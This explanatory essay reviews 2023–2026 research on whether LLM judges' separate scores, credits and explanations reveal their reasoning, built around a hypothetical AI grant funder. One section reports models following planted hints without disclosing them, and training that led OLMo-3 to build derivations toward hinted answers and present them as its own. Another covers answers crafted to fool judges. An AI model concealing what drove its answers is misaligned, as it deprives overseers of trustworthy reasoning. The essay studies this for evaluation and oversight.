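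The macroeconomic agent has a positive Shapley value even though adding it to any other agent or pair of agents lowered the Sharpe ratio. Its positive value comes entirely from the comparison with having no agents, which Pei and colleagues define as worth 0. Without any agents, an investor could have held equal amounts of all 13 assets, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.14. If the starting point is 1.14 instead of 0, the Shapley values fall to −0.21 for the macroeconomic agent, 0.08 for the blockchain agent and 0.32 for the market agent. The sign of the macroeconomic agent's contribution therefore depends on the starting point, just as the sign of novelty's contribution depended on what replaced it.

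The full system combines the seven portfolios and adds separate risk controls. Its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower than the market agent's (1.51 against 1.54), but its largest fall from a peak was smaller (34.1% against 47.5%). When Pei and colleagues replayed the recorded portfolios without the Shapley credit, the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.057, with declines in four of the five runs. The Shapley credit therefore appears to help, but less than a simple rule about how much cash to hold, whose removal lowered the ratio by 0.157.

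Pei and colleagues present the record of each trade, including the agents' credits, as a full explanation of the decision. But they also call the Shapley values "historical attribution scores, not current-period performance contributions". An agent with half the credit may have had little effect on today's trade if its portfolio was similar to the others'. The system also replaces negative values with zero and adjusts the weights to market conditions, so the final weights are not Shapley values and no longer add up to the performance they were meant to divide.

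### Cheaper tests and other kinds of removal

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents need seven portfolios, five need 31, and twelve would need 4,095. Pei and colleagues consider five agents about the practical limit for exact values. The grant formula avoids most of this computation because the funder already has the scores and can recompute every combination without calling a model again.

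*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in systems of interacting agents, leave-one-out often ranks agents much as the Shapley value does. The average rank correlation was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the agents were changed, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The agreement was much weaker, at 0.10 to 0.50, on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. Leave-one-out gave most agents in those tasks almost no credit.

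Asking a model to predict what would happen without a given agent takes even less computation. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, these predictions disagreed with the actual results in 30–52% of cases. In most of the errors, the model predicted that the reduced system would succeed, but it failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. If a funder can rerun a decision without the novelty score, it therefore shouldn't rely on asking its model whether the proposal would have passed.

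Lu and colleagues also replaced agents' underlying models instead of removing the agents. In a medical system, the agents ranked in nearly opposite orders for their contributions to diagnostic accuracy and to ethical reasoning. Replacing the model behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The funder therefore can't tell from an ablation whether a better novelty module would help. Removing a poor module may improve decisions even when novelty is worth assessing.

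### What a signal did in one decision

A signal can change individual decisions without changing average accuracy. If adding the novelty signal changes the decisions for 10 of the funder's 100 applicants, five from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same.

When the score S is a weighted sum, each signal's contribution to a single proposal's score is easy to calculate. Suppose the average scores are 0.6 for feasibility, 0.45 for novelty and 0.5 for risk, which give an S of 0.535. Compared with this average, the example proposal gains 0.10 from feasibility and 0.015 from novelty, and loses 0.02 from risk. These amounts add up to the difference between 0.535 and the proposal's score of 0.63. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value give the same contributions, because each signal adds the same amount whichever others are present.

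The credit for the decision is less clear, because the decision also depends on the threshold. If the funder replaces missing scores with the same averages, the proposal passes if and only if its own feasibility score is included, so feasibility gets all the credit and novelty and risk get none. If the funder instead uses the worst possible scores (F = 0, N = 0 and R = 1), the proposal passes only when all three of its own scores are included. The Shapley value then gives each signal a third of the credit, even though feasibility adds 0.40 to S and risk adds only 0.08. Leave-one-out gives each signal full credit, because removing any one of them leads to rejection.

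An explanation is more useful to an applicant if it shows how a different score would have changed the decision, such as "with a novelty score below 0.4, the funder would have rejected this proposal". This kind of explanation doesn't depend on how the funder divides credit among the signals.

### What the model relied on

None of these calculations shows why the model gave the proposal 0.8 for feasibility. Removing the score from the formula tests only the finished number, so the result is the same whether the model based the 0.8 on a realistic budget or on a famous university.

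The same problem arises when developers remove a criterion from a judge's prompt. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) use labelled examples to improve a rubric for judging AI agents. They describe every verdict as "attributable to named criteria", but the judge returns only a verdict, an overall score and a one-sentence reason. They also remove criteria one at a time to measure their effect. A fall in accuracy when a criterion is missing shows that including its text helped on average, but not that the judge applied it in any particular case.

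*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of the criteria, leaving the conversations and answers unchanged. A judge that applied the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. Some reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them and the researchers describe their check as qualitative. Even so, the low rates suggest that many verdicts depended on something other than the content of the criteria.

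Redundancy can also mislead a funder that tests its feasibility module by changing the proposal. If the funder deletes the university's name, the score may stay at 0.8 because the CVs, the email addresses and the name of a well-known laboratory still identify the university. Leave-one-out would then show no contribution from the name, even if the model relied heavily on prestige. The funder would have to remove all of these clues together. Even then, finding out how the model used them would require other experiments on its internal computation.

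## How a single signal can be checked, and at what cost

An applicant can ask whether a feasibility score of 0.8 is right without knowing how the model arrived at it. The sixth premise is that outsiders can check each signal with the resources they have. How well they can do this depends mostly on what kind of evidence could show the signal to be wrong.

### Four kinds of evidence

| What could show a score to be wrong | Example | Main limit |
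|---|---|---|
| A fact in a document | "The budget includes laboratory costs" | Covers only what the documents state |
| A later outcome | "The project will miss its main milestone" | Takes years, and exists only for funded projects |
| Agreement among experts | "The idea is new to the field" | Experts can share a mistake |
| Only another opinion | "The project is exciting" | Nothing settles a disagreement |

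Feasibility is the easiest of the funder's three signals to check. The funder can see from the proposal whether the budget adds up and whether the team includes an engineer, and can later check whether the funded teams delivered.

Checking a risk score depends mostly on later outcomes. A single outcome is weak evidence, because a project with a 0.6 risk of failure still has a 40% chance of success. The funder needs to compare the scores with the failure rate across a group of projects with similar scores, and it never learns how the projects it rejected would have turned out.

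Novelty is the hardest signal to check. Finding an earlier paper with the same idea would show that a high score is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the idea is new. People also have to decide how different an idea must be to count as new. The check therefore relies on expert agreement, and if the experts disagree, the funder still can't tell whether the score is right.

A developer can also break a signal into criteria and sort them by how they can be checked. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, call a criterion verifiable if code can compare a value in the answer with a known target, and fuzzy if judging it requires understanding language. In the data they used to train a judge, 61% of the criteria were verifiable. But the criteria were for image questions with known answers, so the share would probably be lower for grant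 proposals.

### Checking claims against a document

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, describe a judge that compares a text with a source document. They work at the job site Indeed, where one task is to check AI-written statements about job seekers against their CVs. In a single call, the judge goes through three steps:

1. It lists each specific claim, such as "led a team of 12".
2. It looks for evidence in the CV and labels the claim as verified, fabricated or impossible to check.
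3. It accepts the text if every claim is verified and rejects it if any claim is fabricated.

A reader can open the CV and look for the team of 12, which is much easier than checking a score alone. The funder could likewise have its feasibility module list the proposal's claims about staff, equipment and permits, each with the passage that supports it.

Qi and colleagues compared this method with prompting for a verdict directly, using GPT-4.1-mini and about 476 labelled texts per task. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.1% for claims about job seekers and from 79.2% to 89.2% for the relevance of the skills mentioned. It hardly changed for exaggerated promises (95.8% to 96.0%). On two other tasks, stricter checks lowered accuracy, from 95.6% to 82.1% for job details and from 100% to 91.4% for logical plausibility. Qi and colleagues attribute these drops to outdated human labels, and report that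 a later review confirmed 67 such cases. That may be right, but it also makes the labels an unreliable standard for measuring the gains.

The written record can also help people decide which verdicts to review. Qi and colleagues calculate the share of steps that agree with the verdict, use ordinary code to test whether quoted passages appear in the source, and combine these and other features into a confidence score. On three tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sending the least certain 17–23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71–88% of the errors. They chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, so results on new cases would probably be somewhat worse.

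Agreement between the steps and the verdict is an imperfect guide to whether the verdict is correct. In the paper's own example, two claims are true and one is false, so the correct verdict is "no" even though two of the three findings are favourable. A more serious problem is that the steps can agree with a wrong verdict. On FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, they mostly or entirely did so in 59% of the judge's errors. In those cases, the judge had misread the evidence or set the cutoff between verdicts in the wrong place, and only someone who checked the source would notice.

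### Comparing a value with a hidden target

Code can take over part of the check when the right value is known. Suppose the funder pays for at most 36 months. A module reads the proposal and returns the project's length, and code compares that number with 36. The module doesn't receive the limit, because it might then return 36 when the proposal gives no length.

Yu and colleagues built this kind of system to train models that answer questions about images. The model that extracts a value sees the question, the answer and the criterion, but not the target or the image. They also require the extracted value to be something stated in the answer, not the extractor's own judgement. Otherwise, a developer could ask a model whether a project is feasible and have code confirm that it returned "true". The code would run correctly without checking whether the project is feasible.

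The judge was tested on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 faulty ones. The last three columns of the table show how often it gave faulty answers credit they didn't deserve.

| Method | Ordinary answers scored correctly | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target hidden, code compares | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
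| No comparison by code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All three methods look the same on ordinary answers, where other language models set the "correct" scores by vote. The methods differ only on the faulty answers, and only modestly. Hiding the target and using code removed about a quarter of the undeserved credit for answers that never reached a conclusion.

The extraction can go wrong in the way a model's judgement can, although the comparison can't. Answers written to fool the judge received undeserved credit 21.4% of the time on criteria checked by code and 13.7% of the time on fuzzy criteria. Applicants have a strong incentive to write for the judge, so the funder would also need to check that the extracted number appears in the proposal.

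### Translating reasoning into logic

Some signals depend on a chain of reasoning instead of a single value. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check such chains with a logic solver, a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. Each step goes through the same process:

1. The reasoning model states the facts it is using, any background knowledge it relies on, and a conclusion.
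2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, translates all of this into formal logic.
3. The solver assumes that the facts and background knowledge are true and the conclusion is false. If this leads to a contradiction, the conclusion follows.
4. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the translated statements have a basis in the original facts and whether any added background knowledge is acceptable.
5. If the step scores too low, the reasoning model tries again with a report of what went wrong. After two failed attempts, the system continues with the best version it has.

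As with Logic-LM, the result depends on an accurate translation. Suppose a module concludes that a team can't finish a 12-month project on time because the equipment takes 8 months to arrive and the experiments take 10. This follows only if the experiments can't start before the equipment arrives. The solver can't confirm a sound argument if the translation omits that assumption, and it accepts a bad one if the translation adds the assumption when the team already has other equipment. The same small model translates the step and judges the translation, so it may miss its own mistakes. The solver also doesn't check whether the equipment really takes 8 months to arrive.

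Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. With GPT-4o-mini as the reasoning model, the average share of steps that failed the check dropped from 37.3% to 19.0%, and the share of correct answers rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The gain in correct answers is the stronger evidence of better reasoning, because the system rewrites steps until they pass the check, so more steps should pass even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

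An answer can be right even when some of its steps fail the check. Without LogicTrack, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic problems, but 24.6% of its steps failed. These may have been bad steps, incomplete ones or faulty translations, and the percentage doesn't distinguish them. Rewriting can also increase the share of failed steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share rose on three of the eight sets, including from 55.0% to 68.4% on questions about tax law.

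### How often judges are right about one criterion

Most criteria have no hidden target or formal translation, so a language model has to decide whether a text meets them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well 18 models do this. They collected 2,458 cases, each with a yes-or-no criterion, an AI system's output and a human label. The outputs were research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens and records of coding work averaging about 49,400.

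The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that weren't. A judge that always answered "met" would score 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
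| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as people. The people's labels helped determine the final labels, so the human accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

Small error rates add up when a decision uses many criteria. If a judge is right about each of ten criteria 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 58% of the time. If its accuracy on each criterion is 89.4%, it gets all ten right 33% of the time.

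The judges' main errors were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In the grant system, a module might accept a budget that covers staff but not equipment, or reject one because it lacks a detail the criterion doesn't require.

Peng and colleagues also tested cheaper and more expensive ways to run the judges. When the judges scored four or five criteria for a coding record in a single call, every model became less accurate, often by 10 points or more. For research reports, the changes were small and mixed. A majority vote over repeated calls helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

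These results apply to fairly clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including some that called for personal preference. One removed criterion required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date or source to compare it with. Much of what the funder means by novelty would also be too ambiguous or impossible to verify.

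Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, which returns only probabilities, with a similar model called Perplexity's Decider and three inexpensive LLM judges. The test covered 5,003 criterion judgements and kept harder cases. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical conversations, the five were right 70–81% of the time. Graded scores were much harder to get right. On essays by English learners, Jev and the LLM judges chose the same level as the human raters in only 13–30% of cases, compared with 47–51% for the Decider and 51% for an individual human rater. For one set of chatbot answers, always giving the same score was right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three LLM judges.

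The two studies also differ on whether a second judge would catch the first one's errors. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's. The studies used different measures, and confident errors are the ones other judges are most likely to share. The criteria probably matter too. Judges may each overlook different details when applying a clear criterion, but they may all interpret a vague one in the same way and differ from the human raters. If so, a second model would be most useful for checking feasibility claims and least useful for checking novelty.

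### Explanations that agree with the score

A judge's written explanation seems to offer another check, since a reader can see whether it supports the score. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes one way to test this on a large scale. GPT-4o compares a reviewer model's verdict on some code with its explanation, without judging the code itself, and looks for cases where the verdict is "no" but the explanation argues that the code is correct, or the reverse.

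Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They tested two fairly small judges on medical and scientific questions, and used a larger model to check whether each explanation supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, true-or-false verdicts matched their explanations more often than scores from 0 to 10 did. This makes sense because an explanation that lists two strengths and a weakness could support a 6 as easily as an 8. The funder's scores from 0 to 1 have the same problem.

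In seven of eight settings, explanations matched verdicts more often when the judge gave the verdict first. The judge may have generated reasons to fit the verdict. Judges were still most accurate with the verdict first in five of the eight settings.

An audit of this kind can catch a judge that contradicts itself, but not one that misreads a budget and then gives an explanation that matches the wrong score, as happened in many of the FEVER errors. The auditor is also a language model, so its verdicts need checking against human ones.

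### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, report some of the largest gains from splitting a judgement. They measure how harmful AI answers to dangerous scientific questions are, using the formula

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8.

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refused to answer and 1 if it didn't. E and N both range from 1 to 4. E measures whether someone could carry out what the answer describes, and N measures how much the answer adds to public knowledge. An answer with H = 4, E = 3 and N = 1 scores 4 × 1 × 4/8 = 2.

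To score E, a model writes a ten-item checklist from the question alone, and the judge compares the answer with the checklist. To score N, the judge extracts technical claims from the answer and searches for public sources. In both cases, fixed rules produce a suggested rating, but another model call sets the final rating, which can differ from the suggestion.

Three experts scored answers to 173 questions for comparison. The table shows weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count more than small ones. Both methods used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

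| What the judge scored | Direct judge | Split method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone could carry it out (E) | 0.548 | 0.764 |
| What it adds to public knowledge (N) | 0.397 | 0.722 |
| Overall harm (S) | 0.147 | 0.774 |

The last row exaggerates the split method's advantage because Li and colleagues calculated the experts' overall score from their separate scores with the same formula the split method used. The direct judge had to combine severity, practicality and new information without that formula. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because both methods scored the same thing. But the split method also had search results and a checklist, so the gain may come from better evidence as much as from splitting.

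A further test supports this explanation. Li and colleagues changed key values in 200 answers so that the procedures would no longer work. The split method's average score fell by 27%, while the direct judge's hardly changed. They also added safety warnings without changing the content, which should not have affected the scores, but those from StrongREJECT, an older method that also scores separate aspects but doesn't look up evidence, fell by 54%. Li and colleagues conclude that splitting a judgement without outside evidence is still unreliable.

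Splitting can also lower accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares a judge that breaks an answer into claims with a holistic judge that uses a matched, detailed rubric. Both check the answer against a reference. The holistic judge was more accurate with all four models on ASQA (by 7.25–15.5 percentage points) and QAMPARI (by 1.75–7 points), two datasets of questions that need several answers. On a third dataset, the claim-by-claim judge was at least as accurate with every model, and significantly more accurate with two.

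The holistic judge may do better on the first two datasets because it can consider whether an answer is complete. A judge that goes through an answer claim by claim checks only what the answer contains. If a question has five correct answers and the text gives two, both claims pass and the missing three go unchecked. VERDI's prompt has the same gap, because it accepts a text that makes no specific claims. For example, if a proposal never mentions permits, there would be no false claims about them to detect.

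The funder can avoid this by listing what a feasible proposal needs before the module reads it, as Li and colleagues do with their checklist. A missing permit then counts against the proposal. The list can still omit a requirement specific to an unusual project. A judge that considers the whole proposal might detect it.

### The price of a check and the people who do it

The cheapest checks mostly provide another model's opinion. Jev made all of Rao and Callison-Burch's judgements for about 6 cents in 29 seconds. The LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much, but even the most expensive cost about 0.4 cents per judgement.

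Human checks take far longer. Peng and colleagues' annotation took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case for two independent labels and a decision when they differed. In Li and colleagues' study, experts needed an average of 1.47 hours to assess each case, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. At those rates, assessing and reviewing 100 proposals once each would take 209 hours.

The funder can estimate how reliable a module is by checking a random sample of its scores. If experts check 60 scores and find no errors, the funder can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because a module with a 5% error rate would pass this test only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The 60 checks would take about 88 hours without review. They would give an applicant little information about their own score of 0.8, so someone would still have to check that score separately if the applicant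 appealed.

Splitting a judgement could help human reviewers by showing them where to look, but no experiment seems to have tested whether people who see separate scores catch more of a system's errors than people who see only a verdict. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' study, in which experts agreed more on two specific scores than on a single score for overall harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.81 for whether someone could carry out an answer, 0.77 for what it added to public knowledge, and 0.57 for overall harm. However, the experts were producing scores, not looking for mistakes in a model's scores, and their agreement doesn't show that their scores were correct.

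The funder could run the missing experiment itself by planting known errors in a set of assessments, such as a high feasibility score for a proposal with no engineer, and dividing its reviewers into three groups. One group would see only the decision, another would also see the three scores, and the third would see the scores with the passages that supposedly support them. To learn whether the extra numbers helped, the funder would count the errors each group found, the correct scores it rejected and the time it took. Fok and Weld's review suggests that the passages would matter more than the scores, since explanations clearly helped only when they let people check the answer.

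## What the numbers reveal about the model's own computation

Checking whether scores are right doesn't test the stronger claim that they show how the model reached its judgement. Some of the best evidence for that claim comes from an early experiment on splitting up questions.

### Answering the parts of a question separately

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of having a model reason before it answers a multiple-choice question. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model wrote out its reasoning freely. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single reply. In the third, called factored decomposition, one call wrote the sub-questions, separate calls answered them without seeing the original question, and a final call received the original question and all the sub-answers.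 For a question about whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, separate calls gave the year each band formed.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested indirectly whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one test, they planted a mistake in a reasoning step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning may have had little to do with it. In two other tests, they measured how much accuracy fell when they added a misleading influence, either a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer or a set of solved examples in which the answer was always "A". The model never mentioned these influences in the reasoning the researchers read, so a loss of accuracy suggests that the reasoning left out a cause of the answer.

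| | Chain-of-thought | Sub-questions in one reply | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when a user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example's answer was "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (a gain of 2.1) |
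| Average of the two losses | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls made the final answer depend more on the written steps and cut the effect of the misleading remark by more than half, but it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Writing the sub-questions in one reply made the answer almost as sensitive to planted mistakes as separate calls did, but the misleading remark did more damage than with ordinary reasoning. The protection therefore probably came from keeping the remark out of the calls that answered the sub-questions, rather than from the sub-question format.

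The funder's modules would have the same protection only if the funder removed the applicant's university from what they read.

The grant system passes the planted-mistake test automatically, since any change to the feasibility score changes S. But the test only shows that later steps use the score. It can also penalise good behaviour, because a model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it looks less faithful than one that doesn't.

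### Influences that models leave out

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model from 2023. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They chose science questions that each model could usually answer and planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the wrong answer in the text around the question, while complex hints gave a calculation that led to it.

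The complex hints test an argument that Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. If a model can't do a calculation within the computation for a single token, it has to write out the steps, and a reader can then see that it used the hint.

All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. The rate at which GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint was 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which it gave that answer when there was no hint. For gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, the difference was close to zero for most models and at most 17 points. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always disclosed them. The experiment can't show whether the other models couldn't work out the complex hints or were less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly.

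A feasibility module that has to add up a long budget may need to write out the sum, which a reader could then check. But a model can use a simple cue, such as the name of a famous university, without mentioning it. A module that returns only a digit writes no reasoning, so the argument that complex calculations can be checked doesn't apply to it.

Dhoot and colleagues also studied how concealment develops by testing saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of training. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but also disclosed this most often. It often worked out the correct answer, identified the conflict with the hint, and wrote that it was following the hint instead. After the next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation that led to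 the hinted answer and present the result as its own. This is only one family of models, but it shows that training can make a model less likely to follow hints and also less likely to disclose when it does.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests for the same problem in LLM judges. The judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers kept the texts the same and changed only the labels. The summaries came with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or a badge that sounded credible but carried no information.

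The labels affected both the judges' rankings and their explanations. To separate the two effects, Tapwal and colleagues also measured how the explanation changed when the ranking stayed the same. If swapping the labels leads a judge to justify the same ranking with different reasons, at least one of the explanations probably doesn't describe how the judge reached that ranking.

They reduced the problem by making the judge work in a fixed order. It first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and couldn't edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and ranked them by score. The funder could do the same, which would stop a module from rewriting its evidence to suit a score. But if a module has seen the university's name, the name could still influence which quotations it chooses.

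### Asking a model what it weighed

A more direct approach is to ask a model what influenced its decision and compare its answer with how it decides. This is difficult because common sense is often enough to produce a correct answer. If the model reports that buyers care about the size of a flat, its answer might reflect general knowledge about buyers rather than its own decisions.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences that the models could not guess by common sense. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might like low ceilings and dislike natural light. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without stating the weights.

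They next asked the trained models to make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work out the weights from those.

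The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the random preferences. Their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models had therefore learned something about their own preferences that general knowledge couldn't supply.

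Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new shoppers whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

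These results are good evidence that models can report something real about how they decide. But a correlation of 0.5 is too weak for checking a single decision, because it means that the reports explain only 25% of the variation in the weights. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, their standard deviation is about 58. Someone who used the reports to predict them would still have a typical error of

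58 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 50 points.

With a correlation of 0.75, the typical error would be 38 points. Even the reported direction of an influence would often be wrong. If the weights and the reports both followed bell curves centred on zero, a report would have the right sign about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and 77% with 0.75. An applicant who read that a large team had counted in the proposal's favour could not know whether the report was wrong.

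Plunkett and colleagues accept that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way, so an accurate report need not come from the model examining its own computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that their experiment concerns stable preferences, not the computation behind any single answer. A model could correctly report that it usually values experienced teams even if something else determined its choice in a particular case.

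### Separate scores as self-reports

The funder asks for scores but doesn't ask for weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether separate scores reveal what drove a choice. Models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The researchers fitted a regression to a model's earlier choices and used it to calculate which attribute contributed most to each new choice. The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices correctly.

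They then asked the model about its choices in two ways. In one, the model named the most important attribute along with its choice. In the other, the same model scored each attribute from 0 to 1 in a fresh conversation for how decisive it was. The named attribute matched the most important one in the regression in 61.0% of cases, and the attribute scored as most decisive matched it in 61.3%. A random pick from the four attributes would match 25% of the time. Both methods therefore gave some information about what drove the model's choices, but asking for separate scores gave no more than asking for one reason.

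The scores' one advantage was consistency. When the researchers repeated a problem with the order changed, the top-scoring attribute was more likely to stay the same than the named one. The scores were still no closer to what drove the choices, though a reader could easily mistake their consistency for insight into the decision.

The scores disagreed with the regression 55.3% of the time when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, but only 18.8% of the time when one was clearly the largest. Because the regression is only a reconstruction, Freedman and Toni also checked 314 cases in which the model named an attribute different from the regression's. Removing the regression's attribute from the problem changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the model's named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore usually a better guide to the decision than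 the model's own answer. The test used fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

### When a report and a decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the shopper experiment with open models, whose internal computation they could examine. They saved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 at different points in its training. An early version chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its weights and the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it used. A later version chose only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.92, but its reports had become fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.83, even though nobody had trained it to report its weights.

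The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with what they did. Atkinson and colleagues couldn't explain why.

A neural network computes in layers, each of which works on the previous layer's results, called activations. Atkinson and colleagues trained small add-ons to the early and late versions and estimated which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both the accurate and the inaccurate reporters. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. On a scale where 1 means both tasks use the parts in the same way, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

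This is evidence that a report and a decision come from the same computation, which the stronger claim would need. However, the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't settle whether a particular model's reports are accurate. It also hasn't been tried on anything as complicated as a grant proposal. It does show that two models can make similar decisions while only one describes its decisions accurately.

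### A shared evaluator and separate formatters

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies language models used as judges, starting from the problem that their judgements can change with the answer format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

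The researchers gave five open models the same texts with two prompts, one for a rating from 1 to 5 and one for a label such as yes or no. They then traced which parts of the network affected each answer. They call the parts that mattered for both answers the Latent Evaluator, and the parts that mattered for only one of them Task Formatters. On one grammar test, they analysed 17 attention heads (small units that move information between words) in Gemma-3-12B and found that 3 served both formats, 9 served only ratings, and 5 served only labels.

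Feldhus and colleagues switched off the shared part to check that it produces the judgements, and the models' ratings collapsed. In four of the five models, this damaged factual knowledge less than switching off a random set of parts of the same size, with one exception among the tests. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions, for example, fell from 78% to 48%, and to about 20% after random removal. In Gemma-3-12B, the shared part was closely tied to knowledge, and removing it cut clinical accuracy from 79% to 18%, while random removal cut it to about 56%.

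They also copied the shared part's activations from a prompt that produced a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce "No". If this part carries the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks and 66% of the time on the other. In the other four models, it changed more than half the time in only two of the 19 model-task combinations with results.

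Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to formatters that reject the copied pattern, but they acknowledge that the evaluator's pattern might not be fully shared across formats. The evidence that a judgement exists independently of the answer format is therefore strong for one model and mixed for the others.

So the funder's risk score of 0.6 may partly reflect the network components that turn a judgement into a digit. These components may also help explain why judges' scores change when someone reverses the numbers on a rubric.

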